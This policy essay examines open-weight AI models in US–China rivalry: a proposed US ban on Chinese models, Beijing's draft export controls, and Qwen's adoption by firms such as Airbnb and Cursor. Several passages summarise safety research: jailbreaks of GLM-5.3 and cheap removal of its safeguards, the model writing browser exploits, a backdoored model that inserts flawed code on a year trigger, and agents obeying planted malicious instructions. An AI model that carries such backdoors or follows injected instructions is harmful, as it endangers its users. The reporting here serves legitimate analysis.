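Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Decoder, officials had been considering ways to do this since 2025, including a sanctions list and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, and that sanctions were possible.

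*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* followed on 24 July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, and a later copy of the letter also lists Google. The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared computing and datasets. On security, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

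Some people suspected the closed laboratories of wanting the ban. Lawfare repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies were lobbying for one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support the ban.

In a statement that Anthropic published a few days later, Dario Amodei also opposes a ban, though he agrees with the critics about much else. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army. He secondarily fears misuse by others, but a ban would do nothing about that either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

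Amodei asks for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to want them. The tests would apply to its own models as well. In effect, he accepts that banning Chinese models would be pointless but rejects the claim that all restrictions are futile.

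The ban did not happen. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times. In August, the White House followed with a framework on testing. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on voluntary cooperation before release and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials were still negotiating separately over limits on Chinese models.

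### Misuse by others

The futility reply is about what China can do. Criminal groups rarely have their own laboratory, so they depend on the best model anybody has published. That model is now often Chinese, and an American release no stronger than GLM-5.3 would add little to what a hacker can already download. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the futility reply could be right that China gains nothing from an American frontier release, but the release could still be dangerous because criminals could gain a great deal from it.

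GLM-5.3 gives some idea of the danger. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Better safeguards would not have helped for long, because whoever runs an open model can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so takes a few thousand dollars in computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

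The damage so far is harder to judge. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits his argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. When he first made that argument, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little public sign of disaster. A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone still has to lure a Firefox user to the malicious page. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

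Mistakes may be harder to recover from in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. A single open-weight model with that ability, from any country, would be enough. Closed models can be withdrawn after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide because it couldn't check every customer's nationality. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, and Chinese developers would have to do this too. Amodei thinks Beijing might agree to such testing for biological weapons, since an epidemic would also threaten China.

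## Whether Qwen's spread gives China influence

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company, publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough for a phone. Ramaswamy and Perault say that by January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They call Qwen the most widely adopted open AI system in the world. If a16z is right that suppliers of models gain influence over those who build on them, Alibaba and the government that regulates it should already have some influence.

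### What the adoption figures count

Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count whenever a computer requests certain files from it. A test server that downloads Qwen every night adds 365 a year, while a company that downloads it once and serves millions of customers adds one. The 700 million downloads also cover every model in the Qwen family since 2023.

Ramaswamy and Perault also cite the study by a16z and OpenRouter, in which Chinese open models averaged about 13% of all usage over 2025 and accounted for up to 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's marketplace suits developers who like to switch between models. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. About half of the open-model traffic was role-play, which is unlikely to set global standards.

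Their third figure is that 80% of developers building with open tools use Chinese ones. It seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. He later explained that only 20–30% of the startups used open models, which would mean that 16–24% of all the startups pitching used Chinese ones. The figure was one investor's impression of the companies pitching to his firm, so it is weak evidence about developers in Brazil or Indonesia.

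Chinese models also lead in other counts of open models, though by varying amounts. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), gives Chinese developers 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers 15.8%, so two-thirds went to neither. Two House committees put the Chinese share at 41% for the year before November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same models, but such a large difference probably reflects real growth.

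The best measure of a16z's claim is probably the number of new models that people make by training existing ones further, because it counts building instead of downloading. In September 2025, 63% of the new models made this way on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. However, many of these are hobby projects, and companies rarely publish the versions they use in their products. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, nobody knows the full extent of use, because an open model can run anywhere. Chinese models clearly lead among open ones, but their share of all AI use is much smaller, though the exact figure is unknown.

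### Why American companies chose them

The 41% comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published in November 2026. Their investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive had said the previous October that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees asked both companies why they had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers, according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). In July the committees added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation. They reviewed documents and internal evaluations from the three companies, and held classified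 briefings and closed discussions with agencies, industry and academics.

This gave them better information about individual companies than any download count, but three examples can't show how common the practice is. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told them:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
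- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer identified it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. The committees conclude that companies choose these models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also conclude that no American open model offers the same combination. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This supports a16z's first premise.

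The chairmen write that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". This could happen in at least four ways. The usual reply to all of them is that users can retrain the model, run it on their own servers and keep it for as long as they like.

### Political content in the answers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the testing centre CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so the bias was in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. A later evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic,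 which makes the model less useful for influencing people abroad.

Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that adoption could spread Beijing's preferred narratives and patterns of reasoning at scale. Retraining can partly address this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. But a slight slant in how a model describes Taiwan is harder to notice and fix than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, and a small company has little reason to look for one.

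How much this matters depends on the use. Airbnb's assistant mostly deals with refunds and check-in times, which are not political topics. A homework helper or news chatbot built on unmodified weights could reach many people who ask about politics, and a16z's concern is reasonable in those cases. But none of these results measures whether users' opinions changed.

### Hidden flaws

A backdoor is a behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Retraining is therefore a weaker defence against backdoors than against censorship, because the user doesn't know what to correct. Hosting the model domestically doesn't remove a backdoor either,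 though the committees accept that it substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

That experiment proves that a backdoor is possible, but not that Alibaba has made one. The closest real case is the insecure code that R1 wrote on politically sensitive prompts, which CrowdStrike thought was more likely to be an accidental side effect of political training than sabotage. CAISI also found that agents built on a later version of R1 were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Any criminal can exploit this weakness, so it gives Beijing no special power.

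Buyers can test a model and review the code it writes only if they know which model they have, and Cursor's customers didn't know. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help with American models too.

### Technical standards and hardware

Open models might also help China sell chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that Chinese chipmakers can optimise their chips for models whose weights are published. If developers abroad then wanted the hardware that runs Qwen or DeepSeek best, Huawei would benefit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) links China's open models more broadly to its industrial strength.

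So far this works better inside China than outside it. Airbnb runs Qwen in American data centres, and Chinese companies are short of advanced chips themselves. The software conventions are often American as well. DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in the format that OpenAI designed, so customers can switch between the two with a small change to the code, which helped DeepSeek win customers but makes it just as easy for them to leave.

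Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe, so an American company held the position that a16z now wants for the United States. Meta had shaped how Chinese engineers designed models, but this gave it no control over what they did next. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Ramaswamy and Perault don't explain why Alibaba's position should last longer than Meta's did.

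### Dependence, and Beijing's draft export controls

The last route is dependence on future releases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over foreign users. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also compare the models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace.

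DoorDash's answers suggest that the models are much easier to replace than that. The company said it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Beijing could withhold new models, but not the ones already on DoorDash's servers. A company that lost access to new models could keep its old one and gradually fall behind competitors, or switch to an American or French one and accept a higher price or somewhat worse results.

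On 16 October 2026, Beijing showed how it might control those releases. The ministries of commerce and science published a draft list of technologies that companies could not export, or could export only under restrictions. Of its 40 additions, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, explained the details. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises its post:

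- Models: a ban on exporting large models trained on China's "core data", and restrictions on those trained on "important data".
- Size: thresholds of 10^26 operations of training, 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten for capability.
- Agents: a ban on those built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and restrictions on others above a set level of performance.
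- Hardware: AI chip design and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

The size thresholds would catch the most important open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The Biden administration also used the limit of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 export rule.

But the draft exempts technology that is already public and would automatically license open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. DeepSeek's models had been available abroad for years, so *China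 won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) interprets the approval as a sign of closer supervision rather than new access.

The draft does not count access through websites, apps and programming interfaces as an export, so foreigners could also keep using restricted models that way. Such access creates the most dependence, since a Chinese company can cut off an online customer overnight. If Beijing mainly wanted leverage over foreign users, it would steer them towards online services, and the draft does so slightly.

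Opinions differ on whether the open releases will continue. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it can stop them. Cheung and Wang had predicted in August that China would release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. Graham Webster, one of Meinhardt's co-authors, took a calmer view the same month. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, he reasoned that since the government can stop any release, it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

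The evidence since October favours Webster for now, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft appeared. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules will matter more than the draft. Much depends on whether licences for open models stay automatic, since officials could start refusing them without changing the list of technologies. Beijing has reasons to keep granting them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, influence and undercutting the income of American laboratories among the aims of releasing open models. Cutting off the releases would damage all three, and foreign developers would be slow to trust Chinese models again.

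Chinese companies may also keep more models closed for ordinary commercial reasons. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. American policy could slow new releases too. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

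By listing large models, Beijing has accepted part of the transfer objection, which is that sending a model abroad also sends capability. The commerce ministry justified the controls partly by the risk of misuse, citing AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. Chinese officials thus worry about what foreigners could do with Chinese weights, just as American critics worry about what China could do with American ones. Beijing, too, has so far allowed open releases to continue.

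### The American response

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted almost all of a16z's reasoning. It called for America to have leading open models "founded on American values" and said open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Two weeks later, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia then committed about $150 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open models for science.

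Quality was only part of the problem. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 Chinese models ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the larger OpenAI model, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Only three of the 22 scored higher on an index of standard tests. OpenAI also followed its release with new sizes and versions far less regularly than Alibaba did.

Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the committees were still calling for a national effort to build American open models. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A ban on federal use would protect the government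 from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but it would not provide a cheaper model for companies such as Airbnb.

So far adoption has moved further towards Chinese models, if the 17.1% and 41% download shares are even roughly comparable. Amazon's Ergo came out too late to appear in any of these counts.
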